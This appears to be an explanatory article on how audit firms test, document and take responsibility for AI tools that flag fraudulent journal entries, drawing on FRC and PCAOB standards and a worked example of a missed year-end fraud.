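One missed fraud doesn't prove that a tool has got worse. A tool with a true miss rate of 10% has an 88% chance of missing at least one of 20 frauds. To find out whether the miss was bad luck, the firm could create 30 variations of the missed entry, with different amounts, accounts and dates. If the tool ranks most of them too low for anyone to review, it is poor at detecting that kind of entry, and the firm should warn every team that uses it without waiting for the developer's fix. After the developer has used these entries to improve the tool, the firm needs new ones to test it.

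Companies may also adapt once they know how a detector works, so the firm should repeat its tests even when nothing else has changed.

### Who is responsible

The firm is responsible for providing suitable tools, and the engagement partner is responsible for how the team uses them on a particular audit. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) explains that, in the UK, the firm's duty comes from ISQM (UK) 1 and the partner's from ISA (UK) 220, both of which are versions of international standards. ISQM 1 covers a firm's whole system for managing quality, including the technology it develops or buys, while ISA 220 covers quality on a single audit. ISA 230 requires the audit file to allow an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand the work and the conclusions.

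None of these standards treats software as able to take responsibility. Mark Babington, the FRC's executive director of regulatory standards, has also stressed that people, not tools, remain accountable, according to PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI*.

In the United States, the standard for firms is the PCAOB's QC 1000, which takes effect on 15 December 2026 after a one-year postponement (PCAOB, 2025). The board has since answered questions about how to apply it, including to technology, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Q&As Related to Quality Control Standard* (2026). In September, the PCAOB (2026) also adopted amendments that will take effect on the same day if the SEC approves them.

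One amendment would cut how long firms must keep records of their quality control systems from seven years to five. Some AAERs come out more than five years after the fraud, so a firm that discarded a tool's test results after five years might be unable to show why it had approved the tool. Keeping those results for longer than the minimum would be sensible.

### What belongs on the audit file

The FRC's 2025 documentation guidance divides the records between the firm's central files and the file for each audit. The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of the documentation it can keep centrally.

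| Subject | Kept centrally | On the audit file |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Its purpose, its general technology and the history of approved versions | A short description, the reason for using it and the version |
| Suitable use | The criteria an audit must meet | How this audit met them, including checks that the data was complete and accurate |
| Development and testing | The choice of model, the source of its data, how the firm measured performance, and the certification steps | Evidence of approval, unless the firm has approved the tool for every audit |
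| Settings | The standard design | Any changes the team made, and the data or prompts it entered |
| Results | How the firm made the tool explainable, and how it trained staff to interpret the output | How the team used the output to reach a conclusion or plan more work |

The team can leave out the version number if the software blocks every version except the latest approved one. The FRC also warns against documenting too much, because doing so takes time away from the audit.

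The FRC illustrates the guidance with an imaginary firm that tests a listed retailer's journal entries. The firm combines an anomaly detector with traditional rules, because entries consistently posted to the wrong accounts may not look unusual to the detector. It weights the detector and each rule, then sets a threshold for the combined score. The audit team checks that the ledger is complete and has the necessary fields, records that the audit meets the firm's criteria, and runs the tool.

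Some of the flagged entries have amounts that are uncommon for entries with the same description posted at the same time of day. The team finds that the amounts are correct, so the unflagged entries with that description may be the strange ones. The team examines those too and finds that their descriptions are wrong but the transactions are genuine. In the audit file, it explains why it concluded that none of the entries was fraudulent and why it believes the wrong descriptions are confined to this group. The reasons for the weights and the threshold would normally stay in the central records.

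The FRC's example is a good model for following up a flag, but it gives no figure for the tool's recall, the share of false entries it catches. The FRC says only that the new tool usually flagged about as many entries as the old method, or fewer. A firm could follow the example closely and produce a complete file without knowing its own tool's recall.

### Explanations and tested performance

In the retail example, the team noticed the problem only because the tool showed which features had made the entries unusual. This is the best argument for requiring an explanation with every score. An auditor who knows why an entry stands out can choose a suitable test and recognise when the tool has reacted to bad data.

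The FRC asks for a level of explanation that suits the use, and it accepts approximate explanations that a separate technique produces afterwards. One such technique, LIME, fits a simple model to cases close to the one in question. Another, SHAP, adds features in every possible order and averages the effect of each. For example, a detector might give the average entry a score of 0.1. For one particular entry, knowing only the amount would raise the score to 0.3, knowing only the posting time would raise it to 0.2, and knowing both would raise it to 0.9.

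amount = ((0.3 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.2)) / 2 = 0.45

time = ((0.2 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.3)) / 2 = 0.35

The two figures add up to 0.8, the full difference between this entry and the average. But an auditor who sees only those figures may check the amount and the time separately and find nothing very odd about either. As in the retail example, the combination is unusual, and the standard breakdown doesn't show this.

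Explanations also don't help with entries that nobody reads. If a detector ranks a false entry 4,000th and the team stops at 100, an accurate explanation of the ranking won't help the team find it. The only useful evidence about misses is how often the tool misses known cases. The FRC's 2026 guidance takes a broadly similar approach to language models. Firms usually can't inspect the training data or internal logic, so they may have to rely more on testing the output.

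A firm can directly compare the benefit of flagging more false entries with the benefit of explaining each flag. If one detector flags 60% of false entries and explains each flag, and reviewers recognise 95% of the false entries flagged, they find 57% of all false entries. If another detector flags 80% but explains nothing, and reviewers recognise only 75% of those, they find 60%. The second detector is slightly better in this case, but if reviewers recognised only 70% without explanations, they would find 56% and the first would be better. A firm can measure how much explanations help by giving them to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers.

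A firm deciding whether to approve a tool should therefore consider its tested performance first, especially if the tool will replace other work. Requiring an explanation for each flagged item is still worthwhile, because someone has to decide what to do about the item.

### Approving tools built on language models

In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on generative and agentic AI, the first from any audit regulator according to its *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). The guidance distinguishes poor output from good output that an auditor misuses. For example, a tool might correctly summarise the leases in a set of contracts, and an auditor might mistake the result for a summary of the contracts as a whole. The guidance also covers the risk that a firm's methods overstate what the output proves, so that teams that follow them still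 fall short of auditing standards.

The FRC advises firms to certify a tool for a particular use and to test it on ordinary cases, unusual cases, a wide variety of cases, and cases that target known weaknesses. The firm may also test a tool's components separately. For example, an agent's main language model may misinterpret the goal at the start, or gradually lose information about it when compressing notes to save space, and the error will then carry into later steps. Before fully certifying the tool, a firm may release it to a few teams. These teams often carry out the full normal procedure as well, as KPMG did in its British pilot.

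The FRC reasons that a firm may accept a higher risk of bad output if the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion still falls. Suppose an existing procedure misses 30% of misstatements. A new tool misses 10% when it works properly, but on 15% of audits its output is so poor that it misses everything. Its overall miss rate is 0.85 × 10% + 15% = 23.5%, which is still below 30%. The argument is sound if the failures happen at random, but if they cluster in audits of large, complicated companies, the average could hide a serious loss of quality where it does the most damage.

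In one of the FRC's examples, a language model reads a company's sales contracts and extracts signs of risk, such as refund terms or contingent payments. The tool calculates a score for each contract, and auditors test every contract above a threshold. No one reviews the individual scores, so the FRC regards the tool's performance in testing as a good proxy for its performance in live audits. That is reasonable only if the test contracts resemble the live ones. The firm sets the threshold mainly by judgement and by comparison with other ways of choosing contracts, not from a measured miss rate.

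Auditors using this tool must watch for signs that the contracts below the threshold are riskier than expected. In the United States, AS 2301 also requires the auditor to assess the items a tool didn't select. Neither safeguard would reveal the pump maker's private letter to its distributor.

### Sharing the tool's findings with the client

A fraud detector may also find things that the client would like to know, such as duplicate payments to suppliers. On 16 November 2026, the FRC published guidance on when telling the client could compromise the auditor's independence. Wraight (2026) reports in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* that the guidance explains existing rules and adds no new ones. Auditors had asked for help applying the FRC's Ethical Standard to specific situations, often involving technology.

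Umesh (2026) reports in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* that the concern is greatest when the work behind a finding isn't part of the audit. If the pump maker's auditor finds during the audit that one clerk can both set up and pay suppliers, she has to report the weakness to the board if it is significant, and doing so doesn't threaten her independence. But if she also sends the sales director a monthly analysis of which customers are likely to leave, she is helping to run the business.

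The FRC calls this a management threat. A self-review threat may arise if she later has to audit figures that depend on her own analysis. A self-interest threat may arise if she appears to be demonstrating her firm's technology to win other work, particularly if the client has nothing like it. Regular advice on unrelated subjects can also make her look too close to the managers, which the FRC calls a familiarity threat. The guidance also covers auditors who let clients use the technology to produce their own analysis.

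Auditors don't have to write a formal assessment of every finding they share. The UK's main accountancy bodies also issued a broader draft statement on the ethical use of AI for consultation in June, according to ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit*.

### A fraudulent entry that the tool ranked low

Suppose the pump maker's finance director invents a sale by posting a $2.4 million journal entry on 28 December 2026. The company makes many large adjustments at year end, so the detector ranks the entry 4,112th out of 90,000. The audit team examines the top 100, and the partner signs a clean opinion in March 2027. In November, a whistle-blower exposes the false sale, which exceeds the $2 million materiality threshold.

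The engagement partner would have to show that the team had enough evidence about revenue. The file should record what the team used the tool for, how it checked that the ledger was complete, why it stopped at 100 entries and what it did about the other 89,900. If the team ran separate filters, sampled the remaining entries and wrote to customers, but still accepted forged documents as real, the partner may have met the standards, because an audit gives only reasonable assurance. If nobody looked further because the tool had ranked the entries low, the partner would need strong evidence of the tool's recall on this kind of entry, since the low rank itself is not a defence.

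The firm would have to explain why it approved the tool. Its central records should show whether the test cases included false revenue entries at year-end, how many the tool missed, and whether anyone told the audit teams about the weakness. A firm that knew the tool was poor at finding such entries but still let teams rely on it alone would be in a worse position than the partner who followed the firm's instructions.

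The firm might also have to check other audits for a similar deficiency. The amended QC 1000, if the SEC approves it, would require this when the deficiency in this audit led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. If 800 teams had relied on the same tool in the same way, checking their audits could be a very large job. The amended AS 2901, a PCAOB standard on deficiencies found after the audit report, takes effect on the same day as QC 1000.

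If a vendor supplied the detector, its liability would depend mainly on the contract and local law. The audit firm would probably have to prove that the vendor broke a promise, for example by changing the model without notice or by overstating its recall on year-end entries. The vendor would cite its test results, the limitations it had disclosed and any instructions the firm had ignored. A vendor that promised only to "highlight unusual transactions" would face little risk of liability. Even a successful claim against the vendor wouldn't relieve the firm or the partner of responsibility for the audit.

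A regulator would have to show that the auditors' work fell short of the standards, judged on what they knew or should have known at the time. The missed entry isn't enough to prove this, and neither is a departure from the FRC's AI guidance, because the FRC assesses firms only against the standards. But a regulator doesn't always have to show that the accounts were wrong. The FRC fined EY £1.2 million over its audit of Made.com, a furniture retailer that collapsed, because EY had not gathered enough evidence. The FRC did not allege that the accounts were false or that EY caused the collapse, according to Accountancy Age's *Beyond the fine* (2026). Shareholders who sued the pump maker's auditor would usually have a harder task, because they would also have to prove that the poor audit caused their losses.

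### Inspection findings and penalties

No regulator appears to have penalised an audit firm or partner for relying on a faulty AI tool. The nearest case is a KPMG partner in Australia who, according to LatestLY, was fined for using AI to cheat in a training assessment on AI ethics.

Inspection findings are almost as scarce. Gadzhieva reports the clearest one, a US criticism of firms that used AI to find unusual journal entries. The criticism concerned missing records, so it doesn't show whether the tools missed any fraud.

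Barbour (2026), in *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*, points out that the UK's FRC did not write its March guidance in response to deficiencies it had found. This is only mildly reassuring, because a talk by the FRC's head of assurance technology, as reported in software vendor DataSnipper's *FRC's AI Guidance for Audit, Explained*, suggests that inspections had not yet caught up with the use of AI on audit files. The FRC planned to review generative AI at eight firms later in 2026.

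CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026) reports that 79% of the 116 audits in the FRC's 2026 inspection results needed no more than limited improvements. That figure doesn't separate audits that used AI from the rest, so it can't show how AI affected audit quality.

Regulators find weaknesses in the work these detectors are meant to support. The FRC settles some less serious cases by agreeing improvements with the firm, a process it calls constructive engagement. Journal entry testing was a weakness in seven of the cases in its latest enforcement review, according to Clyde & Co's *Financial Reporting Council Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026). The improvements the FRC required included better data analysis tools, more training and more supervision.

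The lack of penalties is also weak evidence that the tools are safe, because enforcement is slow and, in the United States, has become less common. The SEC and the PCAOB brought 39 actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 in 2024, according to *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025* (Ho, 2026).
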